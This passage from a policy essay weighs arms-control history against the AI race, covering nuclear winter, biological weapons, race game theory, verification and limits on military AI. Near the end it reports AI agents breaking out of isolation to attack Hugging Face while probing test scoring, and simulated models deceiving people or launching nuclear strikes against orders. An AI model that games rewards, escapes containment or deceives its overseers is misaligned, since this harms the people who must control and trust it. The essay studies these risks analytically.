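The timing fits other explanations better. The American arsenal began shrinking in 1967, long before anyone had calculated the effects of smoke, because the armed forces were replacing many large bombs with fewer, more accurate weapons. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles removed only a small part of the total. Most of the cuts came after 1990, when the Cold War was ending. In September 1991, weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush withdrew most of the US Army and Navy's short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts within days. Both leaders worried about who might get Soviet warheads if the country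 fell apart.

Cost also mattered, though less directly than people often assume. Gorbachev wanted to move money from the military to a failing economy. Warheads are cheap compared with tanks and soldiers, but better relations with the West allowed him to save on all of them. Public pressure also helped persuade the governments to negotiate. The movement to freeze nuclear arsenals and the protests against new missiles in Europe were already large before TTAPS was published.

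The kinds of weapons that governments gave up also suggest that they weren't trying to prevent nuclear winter. Many were artillery shells, depth charges and other short-range arms meant mainly for battlefields or the sea. To prevent nuclear winter, governments would have concentrated on weapons that could burn cities and cut the total below Sagan's threshold. The United States and Russia each still keep around 4,000 warheads for military use, well above that threshold. The National Security Archive's *Weekend Read* (2022) cites a forecast that the world's stockpiles would grow over the following decade.

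The prospect of nuclear winter may have strengthened Gorbachev's wish for disarmament, and perhaps Reagan's. But the arsenals would probably have shrunk by about as much without it.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

A biological weapon can harm its user more directly, because the wind may change or an epidemic may spread back to the attacker's own people. The United States gave up these weapons in 1969, although it had a working arsenal and no treaty required it to do so.

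The American biological weapons program began during the Second World War, and by the 1960s it could produce several agents in quantity, including the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia. In tests over the Pacific, aircraft sprayed germs that infected caged monkeys on ships many kilometers downwind. Officials therefore had some reason to think the weapons would work.

In 1969 public anger over chemical weapons was growing, partly because nerve gas from an Army test had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of the whole policy. Nixon's science advisers recommended giving up biological weapons, as did Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them as an option.

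Nixon's advisers thought germs were unreliable on the battlefield. Their effects depend on the weather and take days to appear, so a commander could not use them to stop an attack. Nuclear weapons already deterred the Soviet Union. Nixon said, according to his speechwriter William Safire, that if anyone used germs against Americans, "we'll nuke 'em". Biological weapons were also cheap, so developing them might show poorer countries how to threaten the United States.

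On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its stocks of biological weapons and limit its research to defense. He warned publicly that such weapons might cause global epidemics, but the American stockpile consisted mainly of agents that do not spread easily from person to person. Some possible biological weapons could endanger their user, but the private reasons for renouncing them, which concerned their usefulness, applied better to the weapons the United States already had.

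The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons, but it has no inspectors. Scharre and Lamberth count it among the more successful agreements, though they acknowledge that some parties have broken it.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, then broke it by expanding its own program, much of it through a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

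Both countries had plenty of nuclear weapons, so the idea that germ weapons were unnecessary cannot by itself explain why only one country gave them up. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Moscow also received the opposite scientific advice. In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, which brought money to a field the government had long neglected. Smallpox is much harder to control than anything in the American stockpile, but that did not deter Soviet planners.

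### When scientists were heard

Nixon's advisers had several advantages over Sagan. The government had asked for their opinion, and the defense secretary was already willing to change the policy. Nixon could also act without waiting for Moscow. If the Soviet Union cheated, as it did, the United States would still have its nuclear weapons. Sagan wanted the United States to give up most of those weapons, and no other weapon could replace them.

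The TTAPS scientists mostly had to make their case from outside the government. Two of them worked for NASA and came under pressure there not to present the research. The group announced its findings at a public conference on October 31, 1983, almost two months before the paper appeared in *Science*. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), the story gained attention because reporters back from the American invasion of Grenada had little else to write about. The publicity made nuclear winter famous, but also made it easier for opponents like Teller to call Sagan a propagandist. When Thompson and Schneider published milder results, people could easily take them as a sign that the idea had been exaggerated.

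Disagreement among scientists gave officials a respectable reason to wait, but they did not treat all uncertainty the same way. The Pentagon was used to preparing for Soviet weapons that might not exist, yet it treated uncertainty about nuclear winter as a reason to change nothing, even though the National Academy of Sciences had found a "clear possibility" of severe effects. Weinberger could answer that cutting the arsenal carried its own risk of war, but that was an argument about the value of nuclear weapons, which better climate models would not have settled.

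The research had more influence on governments that had no nuclear weapons to give up. Ross writes that the danger of a global climate disaster was an important reason for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

An earlier warning, about fallout from nuclear tests, did more to change the behavior of nuclear states. In the 1950s scientists found radioactive strontium from the tests in milk and in children's teeth. Parents could understand this without trusting a computer model, and the harm was already happening. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, but they could still test underground and went on developing new warheads.

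## Whether AI's risks could change military judgment

Nuclear winter would harm an attacker even if its weapons worked as planned, whereas very advanced AI might harm the state that owns it if that state lost control of it. A state could therefore win the race to build such AI and still not gain the advantage it sought. Some researchers think a government that understood this would want to avoid the race out of self-interest alone.

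### A race that defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) takes two assumptions from people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence: that it will give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. The paper argues that anyone who accepts both assumptions should be afraid of the race, but it doesn't defend the assumptions themselves.

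If a superintelligence could overpower every other country's armed forces, it could probably overpower those of the country that built it. Losing control of it would then be at least as bad as losing a war. Keeping control would also be unusually hard. A state's lead would be decisive only if AI improved too fast for rivals to catch up around the time that state reached superintelligence. At that speed, safety methods that worked on one generation of AI might fail on the next, and engineers would have little time to invent better ones. Racing states would also move money and researchers from controlling AI to developing it faster.

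Katzke and Futerman also warn that a rival that expected to lose might attack American data centers and chip factories before the project was complete. China would erase the American lead if it stole the model, and would have more reason to attack if it could not steal it. They add that even if the United States kept control of its superintelligence, the few people in charge of it would have enormous power at home, which would make a coup much easier.

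The point about severity is hard to dispute, because it would be odd to claim that a machine could defeat China's nuclear forces but would be harmless to Washington if it malfunctioned. It is somewhat weaker for AI that only designs weapons, since people would still have to build and operate them. The claim about likelihood is less secure, because Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. An official who thinks racing would raise the chance of losing control from one in a thousand to one in a hundred could accept their reasoning and still want to race.

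Their argument also does not apply to most military AI in use today. The guidance software on a Ukrainian drone may steer it into the wrong truck, but it cannot overthrow the government. Such failures give an army reason to test its drones more thoroughly, and perhaps to avoid some uses, but not to fear the technology as a whole.

### Why a government might race anyway

A government could believe that it might lose control of superintelligence and still build it, as Katzke and Futerman show with an example. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. American leaders consider these two outcomes equally bad, so they go ahead because 10 percent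 is the lower risk.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who by their account would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

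They also reject a voluntary moratorium. Armed forces want some of the capabilities it is meant to prevent, such as hacking. Without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work.

Officials can also reply that they are certain of a rival's lead but not of the risk. They can count the rival's chips and data centers and test its published models, but nobody has yet built a superintelligence to test. Even people who study the danger disagree about it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

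But even if a rival's lead in chips is certain, the claim that this lead will let it dominate the world is also a forecast about machines that nobody has built. Rendall and colleagues add that measurements of AI's abilities are imprecise, and that China does not clearly behave as if it were racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organizations linked to the United States constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is in such a race. Officials who act on the forecast of dominance but wait for proof of AI's risks treat uncertainty as unevenly as the Pentagon did over nuclear winter.

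Aschenbrenner instead treats the risk as a reason to race, arguing that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to make AI safe. Weinberger similarly used the danger of nuclear winter in 1985 to argue for missiles and defenses his department already wanted. Aschenbrenner's plan might work if the lead were large and the country chose to use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt it would choose to, since the Trump administration wants AI dominance but has shown little concern about control. Katzke and Futerman doubt the lead would be large enough. They think China would probably refrain from attacking only if it believed it could still win, and in a race that close neither side would have a lead to use.

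### A game with invented numbers

A simple game helps show when fear of losing control would lead to restraint. Two states each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one races, it gains V and its rival loses V, unless the racer loses control, which happens with probability p and makes both lose D. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses of V cancel out on average, but they cut corners and lose control with a higher probability, q.

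| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −(1 − p)V − pD |
| **Race** | (1 − p)V − pD | −qD |

If the rival holds back, racing is worse than restraint when (1 − p)V − pD is below zero, which means

p > V / (V + D)

Let V be 10 and D be 90, so that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. The threshold is then 10 percent. The next table gives each state's expected payoff under two sets of beliefs.

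| Beliefs | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 15 percent, q = 20 percent | 0 | −5 | −22 | −18 |
| p = 5 percent, q = 8 percent | 0 | 5 | −14 | −7.2 |

If states hold the more worried beliefs, each does best by copying its rival. If the rival holds back, a state scores 0 by holding back and −5 by racing. If the rival races, it scores −22 by holding back and −18 by racing. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither state can gain by changing course alone. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think the real situation resembles one.

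If leaders hold the less worried beliefs, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with −7.2, although both would prefer 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma described at the start. The same two countries with the same technology can therefore face either problem, depending on what their leaders believe.

Perceived value matters as much as perceived risk. If leaders think victory is worth 20 instead of 10, the threshold rises from 10 to about 18 percent, and a leader who puts the risk at 15 percent will race. If they think victory is worth 2, the threshold falls to about 2 percent, and even a leader who puts the risk at 5 percent will hold back as long as the rival does. People who argue that AI's military value is overestimated and people who warn about loss of control therefore strengthen each other's case, although they often disagree about how powerful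 AI will become.

Fear gives a state much less reason to hold back once a rival has started to race, because the danger then exists whether or not the state joins in. The second state can change only the risk its own entry adds, q − p. With p at 15 percent, that added risk would have to exceed about 9 percentage points before holding back alone became the better choice.

Both leaders also have to be worried. If one believes the 5 percent figure and the other the 15 percent figure, the first will race regardless and the second will follow. The less cautious government decides for both, which Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse".

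Better safety research could make agreement harder. If engineers reduced p from 15 to 5 percent and q from 20 to 8, each state's loss from a mutual race would fall from 18 to 7.2. But two states that had been holding back would now be tempted to race, and if both did, each would get −7.2 instead of 0. This would not matter if safety research made the risk almost zero, and a toy model is no reason to avoid such research. But partial progress on safety cannot replace an agreement.

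### A more detailed model

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a fuller version of this game, in which one state may be ahead and neither knows exactly what superintelligence requires. A state that pauses can still win safely later. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of disaster. They measure the harm from a disaster, C, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

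Their formulas again produce a range in which restraint and racing are both stable. For two evenly matched states that expect the winner to take everything and are fairly sure what superintelligence requires, the range runs from a C of about 1.6 to about 8.9. Below this range, both states race, and above it, each pauses whatever the other does. The invented numbers above, converted to the same scale, give a C of 4. If the states are less sure what superintelligence requires, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state gains less from racing toward a goal it might not reach.

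In another of the model's outcomes, the leading state pauses and the one behind keeps going. The leader expects to win anyway and does not want to spoil its victory, while the other state can win only by taking risks. This roughly reverses the pattern in the debates over balloons and aircraft before 1914, when governments favored a ban more if they expected to fall behind.

Roussel and colleagues show that a moratorium can be in a state's interest, but they do not show that it is. The 15 percent figure comes from surveys of AI researchers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of the more than 2,700 researchers surveyed saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster of this size. Two of the model's seven designers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The mathematics does not depend on their affiliation, but choosing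 15 percent instead of, say, 2 percent favors a moratorium considerably.

### What inspectors would need to find

In a trust dilemma, a state cheats only because it fears that its rival is cheating, so imperfect inspections can still work. The more leaders fear losing control, the less confident they need to be that their rival is holding back. With p at 15 percent and q at 20 percent, a state should hold back if it is more than about 44 percent confident that its rival is doing the same. With p at 11 percent and q at 16 percent, it needs to be about 81 percent confident.

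A state with the less worried beliefs would race even if it were certain that its rival was holding back, so inspections could help only by creating a risk that its own cheating would be discovered. Suppose any discovery would come early enough for the rival to join the race on equal terms. The cheat would get −7.2 if discovered and 5 if not, so cheating would be worse than restraint if the chance of discovery were above about 41 percent. Restraint would then depend on fear of the rival's response, as it often did with gas.

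The record of nuclear inspections is fairly encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examined agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind of agreement, the strongest inspection system had no known major failures. Earlier and weaker systems did fail, most seriously in Iraq, which came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. Governments then made the inspections much stricter.

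Baker thinks a similar system could cover AI trained on thousands of specialized chips, if engineers find ways to inspect the chips without exposing the owner's secrets. He also warns that weak inspections can make cheating more likely, because each state then has a reason to break the agreement first.

Inspectors can check some promises about AI much more easily than others. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors distinguished the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons each gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that no comparable measurement reveals whether an AI system will do something harmful. A promise to train only safe models would therefore be far harder to check than a promise not to run a giant training project, which inspectors could probably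 check because such a project would need large data centers that satellites can see.

Even the easier promise may become harder to check over time. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make a project less visible. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence with widely available hardware. Inspections may therefore only delay the problem by years.

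### Threatening a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues want deterrence to do what they think a voluntary treaty cannot. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build an AI that could dominate the world, others will sabotage the project, and since everyone expects this, nobody tries. They describe five steps, each more severe than the last:

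1. **Espionage.** Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders quietly spoil the training data or the model, so that it performs badly.
3. **Open cyberattack.** Attackers disable the cooling or power supply of a data center.
4. **Physical attack.** Missiles or bombs destroy the data center.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI.

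Hendrycks and colleagues think data centers are too vulnerable for a state to protect such a project. Building one deep underground might take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. They believe the great powers already face mutual sabotage by default, and they suggest making it less dangerous, for example by building data centers far from cities and agreeing on which projects are acceptable. A state that could credibly threaten sabotage might also persuade its rival to accept inspections.

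The proposal has a major advantage over warnings about loss of control: it can restrain a leader who does not believe them. In the second set of beliefs, racing alone is worth 5. If a sabotaged project is worth -10 to the racer, the attempt stops being worthwhile once the chance of sabotage exceeds one in three. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a rival has two separate reasons to carry out the threat, since it may fear that the project will succeed or that its builders will lose control. The belief that AI is decisive usually counts against restraint, but under this proposal it makes restraint more likely.

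Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will not risk a war over it, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks alone would be enough. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

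The game gives a rough idea of how much risk an attacker would accept. Suppose nuclear war would be as bad as losing control, and sabotage would always succeed and return both states to a payoff of 0. Under the less worried beliefs, a state that could otherwise join the race for a payoff of −7.2 would attack only if it thought the chance of nuclear war was below 8 percent. A quiet cyberattack might meet that condition, but a missile strike on American or Chinese soil probably would not.

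The threat is therefore most believable at the lower steps, where an attack would do the least damage. A failed training run might delay a project by months without ending it, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide an attack. The victim might then blame its own engineers and try again. A more believable threat is also more dangerous, because each side has to judge from outside whether a data center is being used to train a superintelligence or to answer customers' questions.

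### Have the warnings changed minds?

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments already fear loss of control more than they used to. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. President Biden then ordered developers to share safety test results, and 28 countries signed a declaration in Britain saying that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity.

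This is good evidence that concern spread among scientists, voters and civilian officials. It is weaker evidence about armed forces, and much of it is old. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In the game, the outcome depends on how large the perceived risk is relative to the perceived value, and the perceived value has also grown. In the same years, a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, and the Pentagon requested $46 billion for AI computing.

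But in the clearest statement of military judgment, Hegseth told his department in January 2026 that moving too slowly was a greater danger than imperfect alignment. He may have been thinking of ordinary software rather than superintelligence, but he was making the comparison set out in the game.

Researchers have also tested how language models behave in simulated crises. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues asked five models to play the leaders of rival countries, while another model worked out the consequences of their decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* reports that all five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally used nuclear weapons. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models. Some deceived people without being told to, or launched nuclear strikes against orders, and models with better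 reasoning did not behave more safely.

These experiments are a good reason to keep language models away from launch decisions, which several governments have promised to do. But a model playing a president in a written game may behave differently from one inside a real command system, and the models in both studies are now old. An official can accept all the results and conclude only that people should make the final decision. That would change how an army uses AI but give it no reason to stop building better AI.

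Stronger evidence came from a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to earn rewards.

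OpenAI paused some training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The US government's response was more mixed. In September Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States would keep leading China. Later that month, after he met Xi Jinping, his government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next day he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

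Two governments can warn each other about accidents without limiting what either builds, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they set up a hotline in 1963. Such a channel could still matter, because in a trust dilemma each state needs to know that the other is afraid too, and officials who discuss failures with their rivals may learn this. But the talks began without any commitment to restraint, and in November the United States still opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons.

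Analysts close to the armed forces seem to have gone further than military leaders in taking AI's risks into account. RAND, which does much of its research for the Pentagon, has published several studies on the subject. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that risks which build up during a race, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster, whatever the pace of AI, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Officials may find this advice easier to accept than a moratorium because they can follow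 it without deciding how likely disaster is.

The Hugging Face intrusion resembles the radioactive fallout of the 1950s more than it does nuclear winter, because it happened and the company responsible admitted it. Governments responded to fallout mostly by moving their tests underground, and AI companies can likewise isolate their agents better and continue their work. If no disaster follows, officials may become more confident. Rendall and colleagues fear such complacency, and compare it to the way decades without nuclear war have persuaded people that deterrence will always work.

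Nixon's decision on biological weapons is a less hopeful comparison. He could give them up because he still had nuclear weapons, but a leader who thinks superintelligence will overpower every other weapon has no such substitute. Knowledge of the risks would therefore have to restrain leaders by making them fear losing control, and in the game that fear leads to restraint only if both leaders share it. An American order that treated loss of control as a greater danger than delay would be better evidence of such fear than another expert statement. An offer by either country to let the other count its AI chips would be stronger evidence still.

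## Military uses of AI that could be given up at low cost

A government that refuses to slow AI as a whole might still give up particular uses of it. States once gave up certain bullets and gases without giving up industry.

Scharre and Lamberth point out that "no AI" is a less clear rule than "no gas". Soldiers can usually tell whether the enemy has used gas, but engineers disagree about which programs count as AI, and militaries use much of their AI for office work such as predicting when an engine will need repair. A ban on industrial technology in war would have had the same problem, because negotiators would have had to decide whether to let civilian railways carry troops or factories make rifles.

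Single uses of AI are easier to define than AI as a whole. Submarines were also easy to define in 1930, but limits on them, like those on bombers, failed because they allowed some wartime uses and not others. Scharre and Lamberth think a complete ban on either weapon might have worked better. They also advise basing early rules on a weapon's purpose, as the negotiators of the laser ban did, because nobody can predict the technical details.

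How easily armed forces could accept a limit depends on what they would lose, what they could use instead, and whether they could detect a rival's cheating. The table applies these criteria to three uses of AI that people often propose to limit.

| Use | Loss to armed forces | Substitute | Could a rival see cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launch | A few minutes | Human decisions, backed by weapons that survive a first strike | Almost never |
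| Autonomous weapons aimed at people | Attacks on soldiers where no radio link works | Drones whose pilots choose the target | Rarely |
| AI more capable than humans across the board | Nothing they have now, but possibly a decisive advantage later | Narrower military software | Partly, through chips and data centers |

### Nuclear launch

A country whose submarines would survive a nuclear attack does not need to answer within minutes, so it would lose little by giving up software that launches a counterattack by itself. Such software would save time, since a missile from a nearby submarine can arrive in 10 to 15 minutes and one from another continent in about 30, but it could also start a war over a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system was wrong.

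Automating nuclear launch is more tempting for a government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if that happened, though by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the Chinese government's summary included a similar statement.

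The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions, which would cover the use of software that warns of an attack or recommends a response. Under the narrower wording, a president who has a few minutes to approve a program's recommendation still counts as in control, like the Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name.

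Chinese, Russian and American officials discussed a joint agreement on AI in nuclear forces before the three-way summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026). They had dropped North Korea's nuclear weapons and Ukraine from the possible agenda, so AI may have looked like one of the easier subjects left. But Russia was wary that formal limits on its command systems could reduce its freedom of action, according to Fakti's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*.

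The declaration Trump, Xi and Putin issued on November 19 contains no promise about AI. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the declaration's subjects as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. The UN General Assembly had called for human control of nuclear command systems in December 2025. Pravda.Ru, which is not a reliable source, claims in *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* that no nuclear-armed state supported that resolution because its wording was vague.

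Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

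Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should stay in charge of military AI appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. The understanding covers more than nuclear weapons but demands very little. People already order every major operation, so an army could keep the promise while its drones chose their own targets.

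Scharre and Lamberth doubt that a rival could see whether a state was keeping to limits on AI in nuclear command. Pravda.Ru describes proposals for physical safeguards, such as one-way data links and two-key mechanical locks. Inspectors could check these, but only if governments let them into some of their most secret sites.

Weak verification matters less here than it usually does. A state that keeps people in charge of its missiles loses almost nothing if its rival secretly automates its own. In the game described at the start, T is barely higher than R, so τ is close to zero. The rival's automation would still make an accidental war more likely, which is a good reason to want inspections but not to copy the rival.

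### Weapons aimed at people

The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people resembles the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits mines that a person sets off but not those designed for vehicles. Once laid, a mine also attacks without any further human decision, so most states have already given up a crude weapon of this kind.

Under such a rule, armies could still use drones that search for radars or tanks, and automatic defenses against missiles. They could also use the Ukrainian guidance modules, because a pilot chooses the target before the software takes over. They could no longer send a drone into a jammed area to look for soldiers on its own. Drones on fiber-optic cable could do part of that job, but only within the cable's reach.

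The size of this loss depends on the war. In a fight over Taiwan, the United States and China would mostly attack ships, aircraft and missile launchers, so they could probably give up such weapons with little loss. Ukraine is short of soldiers to stop the small groups of infantry who slip between its positions, so it might reasonably consider the loss large.

The line between attacking vehicles and attacking people is also awkward, because vehicles have people in them. A drone could lawfully blow up a truck carrying ten soldiers but not attack one who had jumped out. Parks made nearly the same complaint about lasers and soldiers riding on tanks, but states still banned blinding lasers.

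Cheating is harder to deal with, because an army could install new targeting software as soon as the inspectors left. Scharre and Lamberth therefore suggest limiting something inspectors can see. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could prohibit all small armed drones, however they are controlled. Cold War treaties did this by banning whole classes of missiles instead of only those with nuclear warheads.

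Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022, before small drones began causing most of the casualties at the front in Ukraine. No army that expects such a war would now give up all its small drones, even though other countries could see whether it had. Armies could accept a narrower limit, but other countries would hardly be able to see whether they were keeping to it.

Rules about behavior may be a partial solution. States could agree on how uncrewed ships must act near other vessels, and any crew with a radar could check compliance. The American and Soviet navies accepted similar rules for their crewed ships in 1972. Rules for uncrewed ships would prevent some collisions and misunderstandings, but they would not protect soldiers targeted by drones.

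### AI more capable than humans

A ban on AI that surpasses people in every area would not take away anything armed forces have today. Even Claude, which helped choose targets in Iran, would be allowed if the limit were set above existing models.

A state that accepts the limit gives up only future advantages, and leaders disagree about how large those would be. The sacrifice looks small only to leaders who doubt that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage or who, as in the race game, fear losing control more than they want to win.

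The Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", so a promise about "super intelligence" could apply to truck-scheduling software or to a system that nobody has built. Negotiators would need a measurable threshold, such as the amount of computing used to train a model.

Computing is also the easiest part of AI for outsiders to observe. Scharre and Lamberth describe how the United States cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips made in Taiwan in 2020 by restricting the American equipment used to make them. Governments could use the same bottleneck to enforce a limit on training. But they warn that export controls also push countries to build their own industries, and that computing may become cheap enough to put powerful AI within more people's reach.

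There are signs of the first problem. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. He also wanted American companies to keep their lead. Chip controls meant to preserve that lead slow a rival but do not restrain the country that imposes them, so China has little reason to see them as a step toward a shared limit.

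### The voluntary declarations

Governments have also made broader promises about military AI, none of them legally binding. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its commitments include testing systems, training the people who use them and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had joined by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The first version included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed it before other states joined in November 2023.

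A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague the same month. Great-power support for their final documents has fallen each time:

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the document on February 5, 2026, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* in The Straits Times. The number had reached 40 by later that month, when RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, compared the three summits. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, has 45 names, including Britain, France, Pakistan and Ukraine, but not Russia.

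The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries. That problem applies more to a treaty on autonomous weapons than to this document. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command, which most armies claim to have already. States promise to share information about their national controls only "where consistent with national security". Ukraine could sign the document during a war because doing so required it to give up very little.

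The American refusal therefore needs another explanation. Several people at the summit blamed poor relations between the United States and Europe, and Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments disliked endorsing more concrete policies. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* had already reported that the United States would not lead the discussions as it had before. The summit suggests that states need a positive reason to accept a limit, even when they would give up little by doing so.

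### Whether small limits lead to larger ones

Skeptics object that even a successful ban on AI-controlled nuclear launch would be no evidence that weapons armies want could also be banned. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, partly agrees. She sees lessons for AI in the rules on gas and expanding bullets, but thinks that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. Easy promises could even do harm if governments made them to avoid harder ones.

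Supporters of small limits reply that officials who negotiate one rule get used to talking, learn how to check compliance and produce wording that others can reuse. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control "highly path-dependent" and think the 1997 ban on land mines probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions possible.

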